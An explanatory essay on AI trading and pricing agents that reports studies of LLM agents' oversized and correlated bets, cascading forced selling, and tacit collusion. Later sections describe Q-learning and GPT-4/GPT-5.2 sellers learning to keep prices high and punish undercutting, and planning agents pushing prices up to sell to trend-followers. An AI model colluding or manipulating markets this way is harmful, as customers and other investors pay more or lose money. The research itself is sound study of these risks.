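The stake in the betting example was a fraction of the money, but the amount at risk in a real account also depends on how far prices are likely to move. Five times leverage may put 5 per cent of the money behind a position at risk in a day if the coin is calm, and 30 per cent if it is volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet into six groups by how volatile the price had been over the previous day. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, yet the median leverage was five times in every group. The median return fell from −0.1 per cent in the calmest group to −1 per cent in the most volatile. Liquidations ended only 3.2 per cent of positions but accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses.

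The lab tried to make agents calculate how far the price was from liquidation before they opened a position. The agents did so in 45 per cent of cases but still chose the same position sizes. Of the positions opened with this calculation, 5.8 per cent ended in liquidation, against 1.2 per cent of the others. By the all-the-facts test, this suggests that ignorance was not the cause. It is not clear evidence that the model's own objective was the cause either, because the leverage mostly followed a risk setting that the user had chosen. The agents also tended to follow any leverage that users named in their written instructions, so the users were responsible for part of the short-sightedness.

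An agent can also stake too much in total even when each bet is the right size on its own. It might place two of the 60 per cent bets at once, with 20 per cent of the account on each. If the bets are independent, the account grows by about 4 per cent a round. If they always win or lose together, they amount to a single bet of 40 per cent, and the account shrinks by 0.2 per cent a round.

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, found language models making this mistake in a simulation with 51 US shares. Google's parent company has two classes of share, GOOGL and GOOG, whose hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994, meaning that they moved almost in step. GPT-5.5 at times proposed positions in the two worth 160 per cent of the account, which software that enforced risk limits cut to less than 10 per cent. The model's stated reasons mostly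 concerned each share's recent rise and rarely diversification. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same with Google's shares and with those of two home-improvement chains. The test covered only 40 hourly decisions, too few to judge profits, but the models repeated the error often enough that it doesn't look accidental.

Something similar may have happened in Alpha Arena, where all six assets were cryptocurrencies, which tend to fall together. Claude already held XRP when it bought bitcoin, and it planned to sell the XRP if bitcoin dropped below $105,000. It had recognised that the two were connected, but still risked a tenth of the account on one and about 6 per cent on the other.

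### Short-sightedness, bad forecasts or bad luck

In Claude's bitcoin trade, the forecast was more likely at fault than the size of the stake. An agent that bets heavily because it overrates its own accuracy has made a factual error. Claude stood to gain $1,840 or lose $1,030, so the trade needed about a 36 per cent chance of success to break even before fees. Claude gave its confidence as 0.72. If that was the true chance of success, the expected profit was over $1,000 and the Kelly criterion would have allowed a stake of more than half the account, so staking a tenth was cautious. If the chance was nearer 30 per cent, the top of the range of win rates for the season, the expected loss was about $170 and Claude should not have made the trade. These estimates are rough, because a confidence score is not quite a probability and a win rate for all trades may not apply to this one. But Nof1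 reports that stated confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance, even though it instructed models to use that confidence in sizing their positions.

Differences between the models also suggest that oversized bets were not the main cause of the losses. In the runs before launch, Qwen took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini. Yet Qwen won the season, and GPT-5 and Gemini were among the heaviest losers, though larger stakes also make a lucky win more likely.

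Luck played a part. According to Protos, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money on 27 October. A week later most of it was gone, so a season that ended on the 27th would have left a very different impression of AI trading. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) repeats Nof1's caution that the season was short, sensitive to the wording of the prompt and statistically weak. The models also had handicaps unrelated to their objectives. They received only columns of numbers, which Azhang concedes language models handle badly. In early tests several read the price history backwards.

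In larger samples, poor forecasting looks like the bigger problem. Barton and colleagues found no sign that agents in either fleet could predict the direction of prices. A simple rule that closed a position once it had lost 2 per cent or gained 4 per cent improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60 per cent of that improvement came from preventing liquidations. But none of the sixteen exit rules they tried made a profit, so better risk control would have saved these agents a good deal of money without making them profitable. Xue ran two models through 52 weekly decisions on a US share index, bitcoin and ether, with and without limits on their positions. Both models lost money either way. They lost more with the limits, though their largest falls from a peak were slightly smaller. A simple rule-based trader gained 1.5 per cent over the same weeks.

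The agents also showed some signs of impatience. In the second fleet, 43 per cent of positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point in their first day, but almost half of those closed at a loss. Positions that agents held for a day or more tended to make a little money, while those they closed within an hour tended to lose money. This fits the idea that agents trade on too short a horizon but doesn't prove it, since agents may close a position early because it is already losing.

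In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong gave ten newer models $100,000 each to trade mainly currencies at live prices. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that results after six weeks ranged from a gain of 9.9 per cent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek. An earlier version of DeepSeek had come second in Alpha Arena. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude had substantial losses. DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage and had larger drops along the way. Neither more trading nor more risk reliably brought higher returns.

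A later Alpha Arena round moved to US technology stocks, with eight models in four separate two-week contests. ForkLog lists the four: one gave models news and a memory, one stressed protecting capital, one let models see their rivals' results, and one required high leverage in every trade. The models lost about a third of the money overall, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The required leverage cannot explain all the losses, because even if all eight models lost in that contest, at least 18 of the other 24 results were also unprofitable. Under the same prompt, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Nof1 was still preparing its full second season in May 2026.

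*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful system, which gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 14.4 per cent. But the system traded with simulated money and had a larger peak-to-trough fall than the fund. It also ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the language models' judgement, so the result is better evidence for the rules than for the models.

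Bad forecasting and careless sizing also make each other worse. An agent betting on a fair coin has no edge, so its average profit is zero at any stake, but if it bets a fraction f of its account each time, the growth rate is ½ ln(1 − f²), which is negative for any bet. After 50 wins and 50 losses, an agent that staked 10 per cent each time has $6,050 left of its $10,000, and one that staked 20 per cent has $1,300. An agent that cannot predict prices would do best not to trade, and the models in Alpha Arena were free not to. But the prompt introduced the market data as something to help the model "discover alpha", meaning returns above the market's, which implied that there was an edge to find. In the Hong Kong study, GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even.

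## Many trading agents selling at the same time

A loss limit is a sensible safeguard for one trading account. Barton and colleagues, for instance, found that a simple exit rule would have saved their agents money. But if many accounts hold the same assets under similar limits, one agent's sale can lower the price enough to force the next agent to sell. A small fall in price then becomes a large one, even though each agent acts correctly on correct information.

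### How one forced sale leads to another

Suppose a hundred agents each manage $1 million for an owner. Each has borrowed another $2 million and put all $3 million into the same company's shares. A rule that protects the lender limits each agent's holding to three times its owner's money. The share price then falls 2 per cent on bad news.

1. Each holding is now worth $2.94 million. The debt is still $2 million, so the owner's money has shrunk to $940,000.
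2. Three times $940,000 is $2.82 million, so each agent has to sell $120,000 of shares.
3. The hundred agents together sell $12 million. Suppose sales of that size lower the price by 1 per cent.
4. The lower price puts every agent over its limit again. They sell another $5.6 million, and the price drops by almost 0.5 per cent.

Each round is roughly half as large as the last, and the price settles about 3.8 per cent below where it started. Each owner has lost about $111,500, compared with $60,000 if no agent had sold.

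In general, if every fall causes a further fall κ (kappa) times its size, an initial fall of d grows to

d(1 + κ + κ² + …) = d/(1 − κ)

When κ = 0.5, the total fall is twice the initial fall. The fall in the example is slightly smaller because the agents have less to sell in each round. At κ = 0.8 the total is five times the initial fall, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. If κ reaches 1, the selling doesn't fade, and only something external, such as new buyers or a trading halt, can end it.

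κ grows with the amount of money that follows the rule, with the size of the sale the rule requires and with the scarcity of buyers. Two hundred agents instead of a hundred would bring it to 1 in the example. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the same multiplier and uses it to define a critical share of the market, above which such selling would feed itself indefinitely.

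An individual agent has little reason not to sell. Its sale of $120,000 lowers the price by 0.01 per cent, which costs the hundred owners $28,200 between them but its own owner only $282. Nearly all the harm is an external cost. When all hundred agents sell, each owner also loses money from the other ninety-nine sales, so the agents' choices are collectively self-defeating, like those of Hardin's herdsmen. Knowing all the facts wouldn't help, because an agent that foresaw the other sales would still have to sell, and would do better to sell first.

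An agent that ignored the limit would save money here, but if more bad news followed, it could lose everything its owner had and some of the lender's money. A planner who considered the interests of both owners and lenders would probably let the agents sell over several days, so that other buyers had time to arrive.

Markets had this problem long before AI. Kohli notes that in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell as prices fell. A handful of institutions did much of the selling in that month's crash.

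### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The programs involved were simple algorithms, and the one at the centre of the official account was an agent only in the loose sense that a thermostat is.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave that account in their joint report of September 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual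 trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and hold little at a time. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling too, often to one another. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

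The selling program responded to this activity by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts are traded in a minute, a 9 per cent target means selling 900. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 100,000, the target rises to 9,000, even though no new investors are buying. By 2:45 the buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their value that morning.

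At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, E-mini prices steadied and then rose, but many individual shares were still falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some as low as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The selling program had accurate volume data, so a better data feed would not have helped. Its rule treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, and for a few minutes that assumption was wrong. The selling hurt other investors as well as the fund group itself, which sold about 35,000 of its contracts into a falling market. Adding a minimum price or a longer timetable to the rule would have prevented much of this.

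Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified every account trading E-minis on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts kept to their usual pattern as prices collapsed, buying small amounts, holding them briefly and then selling. This suggests that their programs did not malfunction. Their usual trading could not absorb such a large sale.

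The cause is still disputed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the fund group did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with adding to the imbalance by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his order-placing program had stopped just before the steepest part of the fall. Both accounts could be true, because fake orders could have discouraged buyers before the large real sale arrived. But if deception caused much of the fall, the crash is a weaker example of harm from actions that were each reasonable on their own.

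### AI agents that manage household savings

No comparable crash has involved AI agents, so the evidence about them comes from simulations. In October 2026 Kohli modelled a market in which many households let an AI agent manage their savings. The simulated market has 20 large US companies, with returns resampled from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022. Each household's agent forms a view of the market, chooses a mix of shares and cash, checks the risk and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve their holdings once the portfolio is 15 per cent below its peak. Households consult their agents more often after a large market move, which leads to extra trading at those times.

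Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1 per cent of periods. The fall was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. The falls grow more slowly than the agents' share of the market because the model uses the standard rule that price impact rises with the square root of the amount sold. For the same reason, the selling loop slows as it grows, and the market never reached the critical share in the main runs.

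In these worst periods, the agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much selling as older automated advisers that share the agents' opinions but review each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The market's annual volatility barely changed, from 19.5 per cent without agents to 19.7 per cent with agents running 15 per cent of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

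The most surprising finding concerns the underlying AI models. One provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of chatbot use in September 2026, and the models of different providers also tend to agree with one another. If the average correlation between two agents' opinions is ρ, then N agents contain only as much independent opinion as

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

investors, which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Kohli's estimates make ρ about 0.49, so millions of agents would be equivalent to about two independent investors. Yet spreading the clients evenly over ten providers did not reduce the worst-case selling at all.

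| Measure, with agents running 5 per cent of the market | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| More personalised opinions | +3% to +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when their total orders are high | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% |
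| The last three together | −63% |

An agent's opinions mostly determine which shares it holds. If its opinion of one company worsens, it sells that company's shares and buys others, so shared opinions cause crowding in particular shares but little selling of the market as a whole. Risk rules move money out of shares altogether, and agents with similar rules do so on the same day. Varying the risk settings can reduce this selling because the agents then reach their limits at different times. It reduced the selling by 65 per cent when every agent had a volatility rule, but had no clear effect when every agent had a rule triggered by falls from a peak. Slower trading worked better for that rule. The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients.

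This result depends on the simulation's design, which keeps an agent's risk rule separate from its AI model, so changing the provider cannot change the rule. If real agents let a language model decide when to cut risk, those that shared a model would in effect share a rule, and the number of providers could matter a great deal. Kohli acknowledges that the simulated agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. In the simulation, the number of providers did matter when one received false bad news. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent when the affected provider served 80 per cent of the agents, but by only 0.19 per cent when it served 10 per cent.

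Kohli also simulated past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In the 2020 crash, when these shares fell 39.7 per cent, the agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, which was slightly higher than it would have been without them. In both simulations, only the original returns come from real data, and the agents' estimated effects depend on the model's assumptions about price impact.

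### Investors who withdraw because others might

Agents can also start a rush to sell because of what they expect other agents to do. A working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), which gives its authors' views and not the bank's, tests this with two kinds of AI. In it, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, set up a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. A withdrawal pays 1 but costs the fund 1.25, because it has to sell assets at a discount. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

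(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

where θ (theta) is the strength of the economy, from 0.4 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if twenty others do, and 0.79 if all twenty-nine others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others choose. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to withdraw, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. After 500,000 rounds of training, they all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The rest were 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025, with identical prompts. They agreed when θ was very low or very high, but split at values in between. Their written reasoning was sound, and they calculated almost exactly how many withdrawals would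 make staying a mistake, but they differed over what to expect from the other investors. Some assumed that everyone would choose the best joint outcome, and stayed. Others assumed even odds or prepared for the worst, and withdrew.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now earned a return of 2 with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language models behaved almost exactly as before. But the Q-learning investors now withdrew even when θ was as high as about 0.85, where staying was clearly better.

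This happens because of how they update their estimates. After each round in which an investor stays, its new estimate of the value of staying is 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the payoff. At θ = 0.8, with nobody withdrawing, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the safe payoff of 1, and the investor switches to withdrawing. The probability of such a run is only 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000, but the investors meet each value of θ about 20,000 times in training. Late in training they rarely experiment, so those that have switched seldom try staying again and don't discover their mistake. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that is burned by a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

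The Q-learning investors withdraw because they have a false belief about the average payoff, and they don't correct it because they keep withdrawing, much as in the theory of Xu and colleagues. The language models withdrew because they lacked a shared expectation of what the others would do, not because they had a false belief about the fund, so more facts about the economy would not have helped. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ did help, because each then assumed that the others would withdraw below some threshold. This is a small game with a single decision and one language model, and its results varied with the wording of the prompt. Fewer copies withdrew when the prompt didn't mention funds or money.

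### How close the danger is

Central banks grew more concerned about AI agents over the following year, mostly about their future use. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026, the Bank wrote to Parliament that it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

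In June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability went further in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), warning that agents which react alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals or from public policy. Breeden raised the possibility of writing public policy objectives into the agents' objectives, and doubted that a human could realistically approve every action. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had for years considered its existing rules sufficient.

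By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, and even learn to collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the committee's assessment in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and the interactions among several are hard to control. The committee also recognised that agents could cause these problems while working as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

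In his speech *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in the same way (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Agents might also move deposits at the first sign of trouble, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. They were thinking of cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

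The argument for treating the danger as remote is that few firms let agents act alone. Business Quarter reports that in a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80 per cent of firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Barr also noted that firms do not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, and Breeden said that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious interest in believing that agentic trading is far off.

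These figures suggest that a crash led by AI agents is unlikely in the near future, but they count firms, not the money that agents control. A few accounts can do much of the trading. In 2010, 16 accounts out of more than 15,000 did a third or more of it in the worst minutes. An agent also needs very little autonomy to join a selling loop, since a loss limit that a person approved months earlier is enough. But ordinary software already applies such limits, so the added risk depends on how much more selling AI agents would cause. Kohli's comparison with older automated advisers suggests that they would less than double the worst-case selling, if the simulation is right.

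### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far. Under current US rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. These halts occurred on four days in March 2020. Anand and colleagues favour such safeguards because they work whatever kind of AI the traders use. Breeden has suggested a similar kill switch for agents, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse.

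In the example of the hundred agents, a halt after the first round of sales would give other investors time to notice that the share was cheap. If enough of them placed buy orders, the next $5.6 million of sales would hardly move the price and the loop would end. The five-second pause in 2010 worked roughly this way. But the hundred agents would still be over their limits when trading resumed and would still have to sell, so the price would keep falling if no buyers had placed orders.

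A halt also has to cover the right market at the right time. The market-wide circuit breakers in place in 2010 did not trigger because their thresholds started at 10 per cent, and the pause in E-mini trading did not directly affect individual shares. US regulators later introduced price limits for single shares. Even the present market-wide threshold of 7 per cent is too high for a halt to be triggered by the 3.8 per cent fall in the example, or by the agent-driven falls in most of Kohli's runs. Halting the stock market would also not stop agents from withdrawing bank deposits.

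Circuit breakers can cause some of the selling they are meant to stop, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. Agents that forecast well could make this problem worse because they would anticipate a halt sooner.

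The cap on agents' trading in Kohli's simulation acts earlier. Once the agents' combined orders for a share reach 20 per cent of its normal daily volume, the cap limits them to 10 per cent, while everyone else trades as usual. On its own, the cap took effect on about 15 per cent of days, which would interfere with a good deal of ordinary trading. Combined with slower trades and varied risk settings, it took effect on only 0.7 per cent of days. Applying the cap requires knowing the total of all agents' orders, which no single firm can see. Kohli proposes that platforms add up their clients' orders in encrypted form and release only the total, with a little random noise to protect privacy. With 10 million clients the noise made no difference, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting it triggered the cap on an extra 23 per cent of days.

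## Trading and pricing agents that learn not to compete

Forced selling leaves almost every agent in the market poorer, but agents can also harm a market while profiting over the long run, by learning not to compete with one another. Customers pay more when these agents set prices, and other investors get worse prices when the agents trade shares. The agents can learn this without exchanging messages, and their owners may not know it is happening.

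### How high prices hold without an agreement

Suppose two agents sell similar goods for different owners. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a round. An agent that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 18 in that round. In the competitive outcome, both charge the low price and each earns 4, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price.

Now let each agent charge the high price for as long as the other does, and switch to the low price for good if the other undercuts. Staying at the high price is worth 10/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that holding back is worthwhile when

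10 ≥ 18(1 − γ) + 4γ = 18 − 14γ

that is, when γ is at least 8/14, or about 0.57.

| γ | Worth of keeping the price high | Worth of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 94 |

Economists call this tacit collusion. The threat of punishment keeps prices up, so a patient pair may never have to carry it out. The punishment can be temporary if it lasts long enough. Undercutting gains 8 at once, and a single round at 4 instead of 10 loses only 6, so one round of punishment is not enough to deter it. With two rounds the threshold for γ is 0.76, and with three it is 0.65.

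Two agents with γ = 0.3 would undercut each other and earn 4 each, which is collectively self-defeating for the sellers but gives customers the low price. Raising γ to 0.95 increases the sellers' joint profit from 8 to 20 a round, but customers lose more than the extra 12 because some of them stop buying. Patience can therefore cure self-defeating behaviour among agents while sustaining harm to others. In the earlier example with options B and C, retaliation could restrain a patient agent because the victims were retaliating. Here the rival seller retaliates against whichever agent offers customers a better deal.

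### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple software can find such strategies by itself. They put two sellers in a simulated market, both using Q-learning, the same method as the fund investors in the ECB experiment. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous round. It started by choosing at random and gradually relied more on its estimates, with γ = 0.95. The researchers measured the result as

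Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. Δ came out between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how much they experimented.

High prices could mean only that the sellers had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. When the shared price was 1.78, the other seller responded with a cut of about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Across 1,000 sessions, the forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Sellers with no memory, which could not punish a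 price cut, priced almost competitively.

The experiment also tested the effect of patience directly. As γ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16, barely more than the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. Δ rose slightly at even lower values of γ, probably because γ also affects how quickly these programs learn.

Collusion weakened but persisted in larger markets, where Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Collusion weakened most when one firm kept entering and leaving at random, which often made undercutting profitable.

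### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need about 850,000 rounds of practice on average in one typical setting to learn not to compete, while language models need none. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds at a time. Each of two agents saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was a machine.

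Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit came first, while the other added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, though an honest shopkeeper might use either wording. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers report similar results with GPT-5.2 and with agents told to discount the future.

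The agents' notes give part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5 per cent of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. These effects are small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars can't be the full explanation.

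*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) separates the effect of an agent's patience from that of its training opponent. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to set prices against a programmed rival that kept undercutting it. In the first training run with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, which gives weight to future profit, the model learned to match the rival's cuts, and two copies of it then earned 96 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. With γ = 0, two copies earned 8 per cent. Patience alone was not enough, since a model trained with γ = 0.9 against copies of itself ended up close to competitive prices. Its copies never undercut systematically, so it had no pattern of undercutting to learn from.

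### Traders that hold back

Traders compete differently from shops. Suppose a share trades at $100, two agents know it is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price for everyone by $1. If each agent maximises its own profit, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each makes $12,500.

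Traders can avoid competing by buying fewer shares, just as sellers can by keeping prices high. Each agent has a reason to cheat, because buying 3,750 shares while the other buys 2,500 would earn it about $14,100. If the other agent would respond by competing permanently, cheating is no longer profitable once γ reaches about 0.53. When both agents hold back, the people selling to them get $105 for a share worth $110, instead of the $106.67 they would get under competition. The price is also a less accurate measure of the company's value, since it reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds.

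Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market. Their informed traders used Q-learning and remembered only the previous round's price and asset value. The other participants were a market maker who set prices, "noise traders" who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who responded to the price but not to news about the asset. The informed traders earned more than competitive profits in a wide range of conditions, and they did so in two ways.

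When there was little noise and prices were slow to reflect information, the traders learned to punish cheating. They could not see each other's orders, but if the price moved much further than restrained trading would explain, they traded aggressively for a time, which cut everybody's profit. Dou and colleagues prove that this cannot work among fully rational traders if prices are already efficient or if there is too much noise to tell cheating from random orders.

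In those conditions the traders held back for another reason, similar to the hot stove effect among the fund investors. Large orders have more variable results, so traders are more likely to have a bad run with them and give them up. The traders therefore became too cautious. This kind of mistake was costly for the fund investors, but it raises the informed traders' profits because they all make it together. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

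| | Learned punishment | Shared caution |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more noise | less collusion | more collusion |
| Effect of a higher γ | more collusion | little effect |
| Who mainly pays | investors who ignore news | noise traders |
| If an agent knew the true payoffs | it would still hold back | it would trade more |

The last row applies the all-the-facts test. A trader that has learned to expect punishment is right about the consequences of cheating, and it harms others because its objective leaves them out. An overcautious trader has a false belief about large orders, and correcting that belief would restore competition, the reverse of what happened with the stockpiling agent.

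In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) adds that collusion appeared at low and high levels of noise, but not in between. Both mechanisms reduced the asset's liquidity and made its price less informative.

### Planning agents that exploit other investors

Basic Q-learning agents choose actions based on what has worked before. The same research group has since tested agents with an explicit planning module that lets them anticipate how their trades will change the market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes this work as showing how informed AI traders could manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

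In a hypothetical example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Informed agents buy heavily, and the rising price attracts trend-followers, who push it to $125. The agents sell to them at around $120 before the price falls back to $110. A trend-follower who bought at $120 loses $10 a share, most of it to the agents. Agents that traded only on the news would have stopped buying before the price passed $110.

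According to Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a scheme in which trading agents push a price too high and then sell is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once a large bubble has formed, every agent would profit from selling before the others, so none benefits from keeping to the original plan. Punishment is also weak, because if an agent deviates and no large bubble forms, the others can take little away from it. When trend-following was strong, the simulated agents overcame both problems by using a more elaborate set of price triggers, without communicating. The same mechanism works in reverse, with agents pushing a price too low and then buying.

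Goldstein explains that agents with basic Q-learning did not produce this pattern. Foresight therefore made the harm to other investors worse. Better predictions would have reduced the damage done by the purchasing agent that failed to foresee the broken conveyor belt, but they increase the damage done by these traders, because the losses they can foresee fall on other investors. The sharp reversal at the end could also trigger forced sales of the kind described in the previous section. So far the evidence comes only from simulations, and the result depends on a supply of trend-followers who don't learn from their losses.

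### Whether anyone enforces the high prices

High profits alone don't show that agents are punishing one another. Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cheat for a round, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cheating or from some noise in the models' replies.

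Q-learning sellers passed the test, in line with Calvano and colleagues. They answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and cheating lost money. Q-learning traders went 86 per cent of the way from competitive trading to the restraint of a cartel, but their rivals never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Traders with γ = 0, which later punishment cannot deter, held back even more. The restraint disappeared when the traders' estimates were also updated for orders they had not placed. These results suggest that the restraint came from shared caution, not the threat of punishment. They are consistent with the theory of Dou and colleagues, which says that punishment fails without investors who make prices slow to reflect information. The market in this test had no such investors.

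Of nine pricing agents that used language models with prompts but no special training, only GPT-5.2 in the set-up that Fish and colleagues designed punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising only its current profit would match about 29 to 44 per cent of a cut. But only two of the agent's eight sessions looked like a cartel.

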